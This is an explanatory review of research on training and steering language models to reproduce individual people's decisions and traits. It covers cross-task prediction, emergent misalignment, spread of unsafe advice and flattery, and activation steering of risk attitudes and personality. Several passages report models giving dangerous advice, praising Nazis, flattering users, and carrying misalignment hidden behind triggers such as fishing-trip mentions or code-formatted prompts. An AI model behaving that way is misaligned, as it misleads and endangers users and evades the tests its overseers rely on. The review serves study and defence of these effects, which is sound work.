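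None of these tests shows whether a person's decisions in one kind of situation help predict those in another. In *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) studied this with 601 people, who each did up to six psychological tasks, such as choosing between gambles or dividing money. The researchers fine-tuned one model on data from most of the participants. The model then predicted each new person's choices in one task from a prompt containing their choices in another.

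This study did include a swap control. On tasks about risk and delay, the average error, −log p(choice), was 0.889 with no information about the person, 0.858 with someone else's choices and 0.790 with the person's own. These errors correspond to typical probabilities of 41%, 42% and 45% for the real choice. The gain was small, but most of it came from using the person's own choices rather than someone else's. On tasks about learning categories and estimating values, someone else's choices worked almost as well as the person's own (0.786 against 0.780).

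The gains were even smaller when the researchers left the target task out of training. Cross-Centaur predicted choices better in nine of the 12 tasks than a model that had never been trained to link one person's choices across tasks, but most of these improvements were small. It did worse on one-off gambles, where a stable attitude to risk should have been especially useful.

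## How trained traits spread beyond the training cases

Asano and colleagues trained Cross-Centaur to carry information about a person from one task to another. Most personal models get no such training, but what a model learns from a medic's choices in road accidents may still affect how it handles staff rotas or questions from relatives.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a chat model to write insecure code without warning the user. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues named this effect emergent misalignment. Its cause is still in dispute. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists three kinds of explanation: fine-tuning may strengthen a badly behaved character already in the model, the model may pick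 up the intent or context that the examples imply, or the effect may come from the training process itself.

### Measuring the spread

In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) measured how far a trait spreads. They fine-tuned five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on questions about one subject, with answers that all showed the same trait. To train unsafe advice, they used questions about medicine or extreme sports. In one example, a beginner asks which skateboarding tricks to try, and the answer recommends large flights of stairs and no protective gear. To train sycophancy, they used questions about law or medicine, with answers that agreed with users' false beliefs. They then asked the models about other subjects, such as cooking, home repairs or finance, and had another model judge how many answers showed the trait.

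They repeated this with many training settings, including learning rates that varied a million-fold, and found that the rates in two subjects approximately followed

Φ⁻¹(out) = α + β Φ⁻¹(in).

Here "in" is the share of answers with the trait in the training subject, and "out" is the share in another subject. Φ⁻¹, the probit function, converts a percentage into the point on a bell curve with that percentage of the area below it, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 16% into about −1. On this scale, a rise from 97% to 99% is much bigger than a rise from 50% to 52%. The constants α and β are the height and slope of a straight line.

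The table uses invented values, α = −0.5 and β = 0.6.

| Rate in the training subject | Φ⁻¹(in) | −0.5 + 0.6 × Φ⁻¹(in) | Rate in the other subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | −1 | −1.1 | 14% |
| 50% | 0 | −0.5 | 31% |
| 84% | 1 | 0.1 | 54% |

With α = 0 and β = 1, the trait would be equally common in both subjects.

When the researchers trained all layers, a single line for each pair of subjects fitted the results from all five models well. The line explained at least 90% of the variation (R² ≥ 0.9) in all ten pairs for unsafe advice and in the four pairs for sycophancy learned from legal questions.

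Predictions were less accurate for models left out of the fit. The median R² fell to 0.67 for unsafe advice but was 0.94 for sycophancy, and the typical error was about ten percentage points for both. In 7 of the 50 tests on unsafe advice, the line predicted worse than the left-out model's own average. OLMo-3-7B had a slope of only 0.16 from extreme sports to medicine, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models. A builder who switches to a new model should therefore measure the spread again.

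The rates depend heavily on the judge's criteria. In the same set of medical and home-repair answers, 25.4% were unsafe by the researchers' criteria and 4.3% by those from the original work on emergent misalignment. The relation was still close to a straight line with either set.

### Learning less or spreading less

A builder would like the model to learn a trait fully in one subject and keep it out of others, but the usual training settings did not achieve this. Changing the learning rate, the length of training, the size of the adapter or the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) mostly moved a model along the same line of spread against learning, so the trait spread less only when the model learned it less. In Qwen2.5-14B, the only model on which the researchers varied weight decay, neither weight decay nor the choice between adapters and full fine-tuning changed a slope by more than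 0.13. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also tried different learning schedules and found no strong runs that stayed better aligned in general while learning the narrow task equally well.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, are more optimistic about stopping early. They found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, and it appeared after the model had almost finished learning its task. This may be compatible with the finding of Mukherjee and colleagues, who tracked the underlying trait rather than the learning of the task. A model can learn to write insecure code before that trait is strong enough to appear elsewhere. In models trained on medical data, early stopping avoided a spread to untruthfulness in 67% of cases, but misalignment was harder to separate from the task when the subjects were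 closely related.

Training different layers did change the slope. Mukherjee and colleagues trained only three consecutive layers at a time. For spread from medicine to home repairs, the slope was 0.63 when they trained the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained the last three. The last three had the lower slope in all ten pairs for unsafe advice.

A lower slope helps only when the trait is strong. If β in the table fell from 0.6 to 0.3 and α stayed the same, the highest rate in the other subject would fall from 54% to 42%, but the lowest would rise from 14% to 21%. The researchers therefore also compared early-layer and late-layer runs that had almost the same rate of unsafe answers in the training subject. Across all 1,450 comparisons, the late-layer runs had fewer unsafe answers in the other subject, but the median difference was only 2 percentage points. When at least half of the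 answers in the training subject were unsafe, the median difference was 28 points. The advantage over ordinary fine-tuning is probably smaller, because training only early layers sometimes spread the trait more than training the whole model did.

A model that had learned to agree with users about law agreed with them about money nearly as often, whichever layers the researchers trained, including the late ones. This is a concern for models trained on people's ratings, since the PRISM-X models became more flattering when trained this way.

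### What spread means for a decision profile

For a decision profile, the same spread can be useful or harmful. Suppose a medic takes few risks with patients, and a builder trains a model on her decisions in road accidents. The builder wants the caution to carry over to a chemical spill, where it makes the model robust. But the accident data doesn't show where her caution stops. If the hospital later uses the model to choose research projects, the same caution may be leakage, because the medic might be quite adventurous about research.

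Reducing the spread everywhere would therefore also reduce robustness. Mukherjee and colleagues found a hint of this when they trained Qwen2.5-14B in a useful skill, answering questions about Wikipedia passages. The slopes from the original test to other kinds of text and other languages were again lower for late layers. It is better to measure the spread to each subject separately and add training cases from subjects where the person decides differently.

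A trait can also spread to new cases at the wrong strength. If the medic would choose the cautious option in 84% of accidents and 84% of leaks, a model that followed the invented line above would choose it in only 54% of leaks. Training harder on the accidents would raise the share for leaks but make the model too cautious in accidents.

None of these experiments trained a model on one person's judgment. Unsafe advice and flattery are broad traits, and every training answer displayed them. A person's decisions depend on the facts of each case and reflect a combination of priorities that may not match any familiar type of character. Such a combination might spread along a similar line, or the model might carry the medic's general caution into new cases but lose her exceptions. The relation also describes only how often a trait appears, not whether it appears in the right cases.

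There is little evidence about individuals. *HugAgent* (2025) prompted GPT-4o, without training it, with four people's views on one subject and had it predict their views on another. In all 20 runs, it was less accurate than when given their views on the same subject, but more accurate than when given none. *Learning to Adapt Cross-Domain Preferences via Meta-LoRA for LLM Personalization* (2026) used adapters to carry users' tastes to new subjects and nearly halved the resulting drop in performance, to about 6 points. However, it tested personalised replies, such as food suggestions, rather than difficult decisions.

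Asano and colleagues also tested whether a small classifier could read people's tendencies from Cross-Centaur's activations. For tasks about risk and delay, the classifier was right 75% of the time when the model had seen the person do a similar task, and 48% when it had seen a different kind of task. For the same model without behavioural training, the figures were 53% and 44%. The training therefore helped the model connect similar tasks much more than different ones.

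### Training an attitude to risk

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, came closer to a decision profile by training an attitude with a specified strength. Their models were to value x dollars as

u(x) = −e^(−0.01x).

A coin flip between $100 and nothing has an average value of −(0.5e⁻¹ + 0.5) = −0.684, the same as a guaranteed $38. A model that follows the formula should therefore prefer a guaranteed $39 to the coin flip, and the coin flip to a guaranteed $37.

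The researchers described this attitude in a list of statements such as "I am risk-averse with respect to the resources under my control". They put the list in the prompt of one copy of a model, then trained a second copy, without the list in its prompt, to match the first copy's probabilities. The training cases were open-ended situations on subjects such as personal finance and charity grants, while in the main test the model chose among bets with stated odds.

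In two Gemma models, the attitude carried over strongly from money to computing time and more weakly to saving lives or spending a user's money. The researchers also altered the format, for instance by replacing the odds with words such as "likely". Across four altered formats, the best of 12 trained versions chose correctly 90% of the time for one Qwen model and 95% for another. Models trained on answers to the menu questions chose correctly 46% to 57% of the time. In the Gemma models, training on the menu questions worked as well or better.

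The strength of the attitude was less reliable. On bets close to the tipping point, the larger Gemma model was too cautious every time. All four models also became more inclined to choose rewards that come soon, which was not part of the description. Someone can dislike gambling and still be very patient, so training a model on that person's caution could make it less patient than they are.

### Side effects on other traits

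In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) measured such side effects for 24 traits in three models. They raised one trait at a time with a system prompt, eight few-shot examples, fine-tuning on 50 examples, or reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a judge scores highly for the trait. The other traits moved about a quarter as far as the intended one, and this ratio was similar for all four methods, so prompts and examples can cause side effects too.

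Some side effects were unexpected. Fine-tuning for cooperation made all three models more willing to help with harmful requests, by an average of 0.84 standard deviations on the researchers' scale, and more punitive, by 0.62. Fine-tuning for risk-seeking also increased compliance with harmful requests, by 0.65. The training answers may have contained traces of several traits, so the fine-tuning process may not be the only cause.

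Part of the change was unrelated to the chosen trait. Examples that the researchers designed to show no particular trait still shifted Qwen3.5-9B about half as much as a typical side effect did. Across its fine-tuning runs, the model became more like its version from before chat training. If a personal model starts to show less care for its users, the builder should therefore train another copy on neutral examples before concluding that the person's data caused the change.

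The side effects of fine-tuning are still hard to predict. Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 correlated with the measured effects at only about 0.35. Putting the trait in a system prompt and seeing what else changed predicted them better, with a correlation of 0.58. A builder could try this before fine-tuning, since it needs no training.

### Training objectives

The training objective, the formula that training minimises, also affects how much a model's character changes. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) compared six objectives on harmless material, such as school maths problems, keeping the data and other settings the same. They measured persona drift by how often the models gave answers typical of a manipulative, narcissistic or psychopathic person.

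There was little clear drift until the models had trained on 400,000 to 800,000 tokens. Ordinary fine-tuning then caused the most, and direct preference optimisation, the method behind PRISM-X's pooled model, also caused a clear increase. Two objectives caused no measurable drift. One adds a penalty for moving away from the original model:

loss = −log p(answer) + λ KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π and π₀ are the probabilities from the new and original models, KL measures the distance between them, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The other, odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), combines ordinary fine-tuning with a term that favours good answers over rejected ones. The rejected answers included unsafe ones, which might seem to explain the stability. But direct preference optimisation used unsafe answers in the same way and still caused drift.

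Both objectives have drawbacks. After 800,000 tokens, the ORPO model solved 60.0% of the maths problems, compared with 73.5% for one of the other methods. A penalty for diverging from the original model might also preserve that model's priorities, which personal training is meant to replace. Vennemeyer and colleagues did not test whether it does.

One person's few hundred decisions will usually contain far fewer than 400,000 tokens, unless the builder repeats them many times. Training on so little data doesn't guarantee stability. Hunter and colleagues found side effects after training on only 50 examples, with a learning rate ten times higher.

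### Limiting the spread during training

Builders can screen the training data for unwanted traits or change the prompts paired with it. In inoculation prompting, the training prompt asks for the unwanted trait, and the builder removes this request after training. For example, a company that trains a model on a manager's ratings might add "You flatter people" to every training prompt. The model can then learn to link the flattery to the instruction, which makes it less likely to flatter by default. The builder has to know which trait to expect, and in Vennemeyer and colleagues' tests the method reduced persona drift little or not at all.

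*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) applies this idea at an earlier stage of training. After later fine-tuning on risky advice, the model gave misaligned answers 21% of the time instead of 49% in the training subject, and 17% instead of 41% in other subjects. The two rates fell by almost the same proportion, so the model seems to have learned less of the trait rather than confined it to the training subject. Ordinary inoculation prompting worked about as well outside the training subject and better inside it.

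*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) mixed examples of a model reporting on itself into the training data. For GPT-4.1, this limited misalignment better than inoculation prompting or adding harmless examples did. The training data in this comparison consisted of unpopular aesthetic preferences, which suggests that training on a personal profile can cause misalignment even when the profile contains nothing more harmful than unusual tastes.

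These defences can also hide a trait without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. In another experiment, they mixed ordinary chat with insecure code. When insecure code made up 20% of the mix, misaligned answers were normally very rare but rose to 22.3% when the prompt asked for answers formatted as computer code.

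Inoculation prompting had the same weakness. After training on insecure code with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant", GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers even when a new prompt told it to be direct and honest. The original model did not do this under the same new prompt. Further training on 10,000 harmless examples worked better. After it, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time under the code-like prompt.

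A builder who tests a personal model only with general questions could easily miss this kind of trait. Tests of the medic's model should also include questions that share the format and vocabulary of accident reports but are about something else, such as which colleague to promote.

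## Steering activations: risk attitudes, personality traits and named people

A builder usually has to retrain a fine-tuned model to make it more or less cautious. With activation steering, the builder only has to change one number, the α in h' = h + αv, and can do so between answers. With a vector for each of a person's priorities, the builder could in principle set each priority to the right strength. Attitude to risk is a good test of this idea because it matters in many decisions and researchers can measure it from choices alone.

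### A steering vector made from gambles

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, built a vector from a model's own choices. They offered Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google, two gambles at a time. Every gamble could pay $0, $50 or $100, with only the probabilities varying. After each choice, they kept the chosen gamble and replaced the other with a random new one. The model then chose again, with no record of earlier rounds.

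Over 3,000 choices, the gambles that the model kept form a map of its preferences. Let π(z) stand for how strongly the model prefers gamble z. If it picks a new gamble z′ over the current one z with probability

π(z′) / (π(z) + π(z′)),

then in the long run each gamble turns up in proportion to its π. A gamble that the model prefers three times as strongly as another turns up three times as often. Statisticians call this method Markov chain Monte Carlo.

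The researchers then showed the model each gamble separately, asked for one word on how appealing it was, and recorded the activations. A regression linked the two sets of data:

preference for a gamble ≈ b + v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + …,

where h₁, h₂, … are the activations at one layer. The fitted coefficients v₁, v₂, … are the steering vector.

They compared this vector with two others. One came from a similar regression that used the model's stated willingness to pay for each gamble. The other was the average difference in activations between words such as "danger" and "gamble" and words such as "safety" and "caution". *From Weights to Activations* (2026) describes an earlier version of this second method that used pairs such as "Love" and "Hate".

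The main test had four choices. One was between an 80% chance of winning $4,000 and a sure $3,000, and another was between a 5% chance of winning $100 and a sure $5. The other two replaced these gains with losses. Both regression vectors made the model gamble more when α was positive and less when it was negative. The vector from word pairs had little effect.

The effect also appeared in tasks without gambles. The model rated the risk of 150 activities, such as bungee jumping or cheating on an exam, and the vector derived from choices shifted these ratings most. When the model completed sentences about the activities, steering towards risk produced more phrases such as "slightly risky", and steering towards caution produced more disapproval. Individual sentences were less consistent, and in one the model still called cheating "a very bad idea" when steered towards risk.

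However, no single vector produced all these effects. The researchers made a vector for each layer and chose the best layer separately for each test, layer 39 for choices and layer 8 for ratings. The two regression methods also produced different vectors for risk preference. Their correlation was 0.64 at layer 41 but −0.63 at layer 1, where they partly opposed each other. The map of preferences may also partly reflect something other than attitude to risk, since anyone would prefer a gamble with a higher chance of $100.

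The method failed to shift the choices of a smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, which picked the risky option every time. Steering towards risk could not raise that rate, and steering towards caution, which should have lowered it, had almost no effect.

The researchers tried only to make the model more or less willing to take risks, not to match it to a particular person. Psychologists first used the gamble procedure on people, so a builder could use it to map one person's preferences and then adjust α until the model's choices resembled that person's, although few people would sit through 3,000 choices.

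### Talking about risk and taking it

A vector that changes what a model writes about risk may not change how much risk it takes. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, tested this on four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models played two games in which they decided how much risk to take, by turning over cards or pumping up a balloon. They also answered two questionnaires, one on general personality and one on willingness to take risks.

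The researchers made vectors from four kinds of material and compared them with random vectors of the same strength. The table shows each median effect relative to the variation among the random vectors. The researchers counted an effect only if this value was at least 3.5.

| Source of the vector | Choices in the games | Questionnaire answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own choices in the game | 42.1 | 1.8 |
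| Instructions to take or avoid risks in the game | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risk) |
| Descriptions of a person who takes risks | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Personality profiles that don't mention risk | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Vectors built from descriptions made the models describe themselves as risk-takers but never clearly changed how they played, even at eight times the usual strength. Vectors built from the models' own choices changed their play a great deal in the game those choices came from, but had only 7% as much effect in the other game.

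Instructions seemed to affect both the model's questionnaire answers and its play in the games, but most of the effect on play came from surface cues, such as a tendency to pick larger numbers. When the researchers removed these cues from the vectors, 32% of the effect on play remained. They also combined a vector that changed play with one that changed questionnaire answers, giving the two opposite signs. In 69% to 89% of these combinations, the model described itself as more cautious while taking more risks, or the reverse.

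This is a serious problem for anyone who checks a steered model with a questionnaire. It also makes the transfer from gambles to ratings look less certain. Kocielnik and colleagues steered the same layers in every test, while Zhu, Yan and Griffiths picked the best layer for each. The tasks also differed, since rating bungee jumping as less risky is not the same as expressing willingness to do it.

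Some directions that look meaningful do not control behaviour. *Representation Without Control* (2026) steered a Gemma model along a direction linked to the difference between final losses and paper losses. Steering either way slightly raised the average bet but didn't change the median.

### Setting the strength

Even so, steering may be better than prompting at producing a moderate attitude. In *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025), prompts that asked for increasing risk aversion changed a model's choice between a startup and a bond fund in sudden jumps. GPT-5.5 showed the same jumps as a much smaller model. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) used both prompts and a steering vector to make models fearful. With prompts, some models almost never gambled, while with the steering vector, models that reason before answering changed more gradually, though not all in the same way.

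Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, had a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, choose between 50 tokens for certain and a 50% chance of n tokens, with n between 10 and 180. Someone who cares only about the average payout should start gambling when n passes 100. A more cautious person might wait until n reaches 150, so the switching point measures a person's attitude to risk.

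Two kinds of vector were used to steer the model. One came from a probe, a simple classifier that learns to tell safe examples from risky ones by their activations. The other came from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks activations down into features that people can often label, such as attitude to risk. Both often worked better than a prompt that only described a persona. The advantage narrowed when the prompt included six solved examples or an instruction to reason step by step.

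The probe gave the finest control. Fan and colleagues say it lets researchers target a specific degree of risk aversion. A builder could set the target by asking a real person just a dozen or so lottery questions. However, the resulting α would reflect that person's attitude to one kind of lottery. Little carried over between the card and balloon games, so the builder should measure the person again for medical or financial decisions.

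### Steering towards an individual

An earlier project, Zhu, Yang and Zhang's *Personality Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024), did try to match individuals, though on a questionnaire. It used the answers of 307,313 people to two personality tests, one with 120 statements and one with 300. The researchers picked 300 people who represented the range of answers. For each person, they used the answers to the shorter test to steer a model with a method called Personality Activation Search, then had the model predict the person's answers to the longer one.

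The method turns the statements into examples that end in "yes" or "no" and records the activations of each attention head, a part of a layer that passes information between tokens. It trains a small classifier on each head to tell the two kinds of example apart, keeps the heads whose classifiers work best, and shifts their activations in the classifier's direction. It then searches for the strength of the shift that brings the model closest to the person. This produces about 1,000 numbers per person and takes about a sixth as long as reinforcement learning.

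The table adds up the average errors for the five traits in the questionnaire, so lower is better. Each answer was on a five-point scale.

| Method | Llama-3 8B | Llama-3 70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality Activation Search | 4.41 | 4.74 | – |
| Few-shot examples | 5.96 | 5.21 | 4.42 |
| Personality description in the prompt | 7.03 | 7.12 | 7.71 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 7.45 | 7.21 | – |
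| Reinforcement learning | 7.62 | 7.54 | – |

Steering did best on both Llama models, with an average error of 0.88 points per answer on the smaller one. GPT-4o did equally well with examples in the prompt, which doesn't require access to the weights.

The comparison with preference training is less impressive than it looks, because both kinds of preference training had probably learned very little about the person. Both were wrong by about 1.5 points. If someone's answers are spread evenly over the five options, random guessing is wrong by 1.6 points on average, and always giving the middle answer is wrong by 1.2. The test was also not fully held out, because the longer questionnaire includes the 120 statements from the shorter one.

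In a small test, human evaluators compared the 70B model's steered and unsteered answers to ordinary requests. They preferred the answers steered towards their own questionnaire results 38% of the time, had no preference 31% of the time, and preferred the unsteered answers the remaining 31%.

Other researchers later tested Personality Activation Search in *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). It scored 6.93 out of 10, compared with 8.39 for a simple prompt. But the test asked models to display one trait as strongly as possible, so a method that tunes a model to one person's mixture of moderate answers could do badly on it and still be useful.

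Questionnaires of this kind measure the Big Five (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), which may not be the best traits for predicting decisions. *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (2026) compared how closely different sets of traits could match individual people's play in economic games. Agreeableness gave the best match of any single trait. With two or more traits, a set chosen from economics did better, and four economic traits matched people slightly better than all five Big Five traits together.

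### Traits, pirates and Marie Curie

Bas and Novak compared steering and prompting on 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. The behaviours included personality traits, types of people such as pirates and vegans, and public figures such as Marie Curie and Alan Turing. GPT-4.1 scored how strongly each answer showed the intended behaviour, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Target | Steered | Prompted |
|---|---|---|
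| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Types of people | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering slightly beat prompting on personality traits but did far worse on public figures. It also made answers less relevant to the question (an average score of 44.0, compared with around 80 for prompted models) and less coherent (49.3, compared with about 88). These averages cover all trials, so they may include results from steering strengths that would be unsuitable in practice.

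Relevance and coherence fell as α grew, even in the low range where the trait was still getting stronger. Simple geometry may explain both this and why the trait fades when α is too high. Suppose an activation has length 10, and the steering vector has length 1 and is at a right angle to it. With α = 2, the vector accounts for 4% of the squared length of the sum (4/104), so most of the information about the question survives. With α = 20, it accounts for 80% (400/500). The later layers then receive input unlike any in their training, so the text becomes incoherent and no longer shows the trait.

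It is hard to predict how well a vector will work. The size of the difference between the contrasting examples was almost uncorrelated with the result (−0.045). More examples helped with the one persona shown in detail, a vegan, because the vector could be applied more strongly before quality collapsed.

Bas and Novak attribute the gap between traits and public figures to the kind of information each requires. Extraversion is a general tendency, which a constant push can increase. Playing Marie Curie requires facts about her life and work, and a vector that pushes every token in the same direction can't supply them at the right moments. They steered only one layer of one small model, so steering other layers or larger models might work better.

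The test of public figures measured imitation, so it doesn't show how well steering would reproduce a person's decisions. Still, a person's judgment may be hard to capture for a similar reason. A doctor may be cautious about drugs and bold about surgery, but a vector for caution would push both decisions toward caution. The builder would need a different steering strength for each kind of decision, and a way to tell which kind the model is making.

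### Newer ways to steer

In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) first measured how a prompt changes a model's activations by running the same answer through the model with and without an instruction such as "be flattering" and subtracting one set of activations from the other. The instruction strongly changed the activations at some tokens and barely changed them at others, while ordinary steering changes them equally at every token.

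Their method therefore calculates a separate strength for each token:

h' = h + α λ(h) v, with λ(h) = max(0, w·h + b).

Training sets v, w and b so that the steered activations resemble the prompted ones. It uses only answers in which the prompt worked, so steering can in principle outperform the prompt it imitates. The next table shows how strongly answers displayed three traits (malice, sycophancy and making things up) when the text was as coherent as prompted text.

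| Model | Simple vector, one layer | Trained vectors, fixed strength, all layers | Trained vectors, strength set per token, all layers | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28.9 | 95.8 | 92.5 | 91.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.2 | 91.3 | 96.4 | 95.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 34.8 | 83.6 | 83.9 | 71.6 |

The full method beat prompting on all three models, but the margin was clear only on Qwen. A fixed strength worked almost as well, so most of the improvement over the simple vector came from training the vectors and applying them at every layer. On AxBench, which tests hundreds of concepts on a scale from 0 to 2, the method scored 0.871 against 0.731 for prompting on a small Gemma model, and 1.120 against 1.075 on a larger one. It did not consistently beat prompting on formatting instructions.

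If a description of a person leads the model to stereotype them, a decision profile built by training a vector to imitate the prompted answers will probably reproduce the stereotype, unless the builder filters those answers against the person's real decisions.

To combine traits, Feng and colleagues made ten vectors, one for each end of each Big Five trait, and added them together with separate strengths. On a test of single traits, the vectors scored 9.60 out of 10, compared with 9.61 for fine-tuning and 9.43 for the best prompt. The vectors also combined well. When they held the strength of "outgoing" fixed, each extra unit of "compassionate" raised agreeableness by about 5 points out of 100 and extraversion by only 0.6.

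But the same α meant very different things for different traits. The figures below are trait scores out of 100 for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Vector | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 |
| Nervous | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Self-interested | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |
| Dependable | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |

The model was already about as dependable as the scale allows, and its earlier training seems to have made self-interest hard to induce. Copying a person's trait scores directly into the steering strengths would produce the wrong mixture of traits. The effect also depends on the layer; at α = 1, the "careless" vector scored 84.4 at layer 20 but less than 18 at layers 15 and 25.

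Both that study and *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found that steering can move some traits further than others, but the second gives less support for combining traits. It reports that two traits that respond well to steering can interfere with each other, and it rejects the common picture of a slider for each trait. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites further evidence on each side, including a study in which the Big Five directions depended on one another. It is safest to test each combination rather than rely on tests of the separate vectors.

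Steering can also be very brief. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, steered only the last token of the prompt, or that token and the next few, and then let the model continue alone. An attention head takes a weighted average of what the earlier tokens contribute,

output = Σ aⱼcⱼ / Σ aⱼ,

where cⱼ is the contribution of token j and aⱼ is the attention it gets. Adding a word to the prompt adds a term to this average. The researchers proved that, under simplifying assumptions, steering an existing token can produce exactly the same output, because it changes both the token's contribution and the attention it gets. Strength can partly replace duration. If five tokens get equal attention and steering doesn't change it, a strength of 5 on one token matches a strength of 1 on all five.

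In tests on four models and five tasks, brief steering often kept much of the effect of continuous steering and reduced accuracy less on knowledge or maths questions. It could change the format of a final answer that came after a long chain of reasoning. The researchers did not establish how the effect lasts. Brief steering may leave a lasting change in the model's internal state, or it may change the first words, which then guide the rest. Prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and one of two formatting tasks, while steering was stronger on safety and the other formatting task. The researchers did not test personality traits or individuals, but the method may suit decisions in which the model gives its choice before its reasons.

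### Side effects

Steering one trait often moves others. Feng and colleagues found a cosine similarity of 0.75 between the vectors for "calm" and "dependable", and 0.64 between those for "outgoing" and "careless", where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no overlap. They attribute this to stereotypes in the training text. An outgoing, meticulous person would therefore be harder to represent than someone who fits the stereotype.

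The size of the leakage was at least predictable in their tests. Steering towards "nervous" at α = 2 raised nervousness by 83.8 points and carelessness by 15.4. When they added the vectors for "inventive" and "nervous", carelessness rose by exactly the sum of the two separate side effects. A builder could measure these side effects once and partly cancel them by subtracting some of the "careless" vector.

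Steering towards ordinary personality traits also made the model slightly more or less likely to comply with harmful requests, depending on the trait. None of these traits is obviously related to harm, so a builder who matches a model to a harmless person could weaken its safeguards without noticing. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that steering can also produce the broad misbehaviour that researchers first found after fine-tuning. It cites earlier evidence that a steering vector may work on some inputs but fail or have the opposite effect on others, so a few successful examples are not enough to show that a steered model is safe.

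Steering may leave general ability intact, but the evidence is limited. A version of the combined-vector method that automatically sets the steering strengths for each message barely changed scores on a broad knowledge test, mainly because it set them close to zero for those questions. It is unclear how well the model would have done with a person's full profile applied, which is how a medical or financial assistant would have to run.

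An auditor who has the vector, the layer and the strength can reproduce a steered model exactly and compare it with the unsteered one. The vector is only a list of numbers, and its label may be wrong, as with the vectors that changed how a model described itself but not how it played. Researchers also use such vectors to monitor models for unwanted traits, which requires a vector to track a trait but not to control behaviour. To check a person's profile, the auditor would have to compare the steered model's decisions with that person's, at the strength the builder uses.

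## Several methods on one task: twins that rate a stranger for their owners

Methods are hard to compare across studies that use different people, models and tasks. *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* tried several methods on the same 710 people. Each person's digital twin had a first conversation with a stranger's twin and then rated how much it liked its partner. The two owners had met in real life and answered the same question about each other. The researchers had in mind a matchmaking service that could let users' twins meet first and recommend a date when the twins get on.

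*CogniPair* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier system with the same lead author, simulated speed dates between 551 twins and reported a correlation of 0.72 with real match patterns. Participants agreed with their own twins' choices 74% of the time. But a twin that always said no would also agree with a choosy dater most of the time. We also can't tell from either figure whether the useful information came from the simulated date or from the twin's judgment of it, but the new study separates the two.

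### Real calls and simulated ones

The real conversations come from *The CANDOR corpus* by Reece, Cooney and colleagues (2023). In 2020 they paired American strangers by availability alone and asked them to talk by video for at least 25 minutes, as if they had met at a social event. Afterwards, each person rated the other. Many of the 1,456 participants made several calls, so the researchers who made the twins could build a person's twin from some calls and test it on another. They set aside 355 calls for testing, and no person appeared in more than one of these.

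For each test call, the two people's twins held a text conversation, four times over. Each twin then answered the question "How much do you like your conversation partner?" on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers took the average of the model's probabilities for the seven answers:

rating = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + … + 7 × p(7).

A twin that puts equal probability on 5 and 6 therefore gives a rating of 5.5. For each pair, the researchers averaged the ratings from both twins across all four conversations. They then calculated the rank correlation between these averages and the averages of the two real ratings. The correlation is 1 if the twins put the pairs in the same order as the people did and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

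All the twins ran on Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. The basic twin had a persona card in its system prompt, with the owner's age, sex, education and Big Five scores. The card also contained three excerpts of about 400 words from the owner's other calls, and the prompt told the twin to talk as it did in them. Three other versions kept the card and added something:

- an adapter, shared by all the twins, that the researchers had trained to predict what people said in their excerpts;
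- a steering vector for each person, which combined a part fitted to that person's speech with a part calculated from their Big Five scores;
- both the adapter and the vector.

For comparison, the researchers fitted two regressions that used no language model. One predicted liking from both people's questionnaires. The other also used ratings from their other calls, which covered how much they liked their partners, how much those partners liked them and how much they enjoyed talking.

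### A planned round and an exploratory one

The researchers fixed the design and analysis of the first round before looking at any real ratings. The main comparison was between the twin with both additions and the basic twin. The correlation was 0.077 lower with the additions (95% confidence interval for the difference, −0.192 to 0.039). Making twins talk more like their owners therefore brought no detectable benefit or harm in this round.

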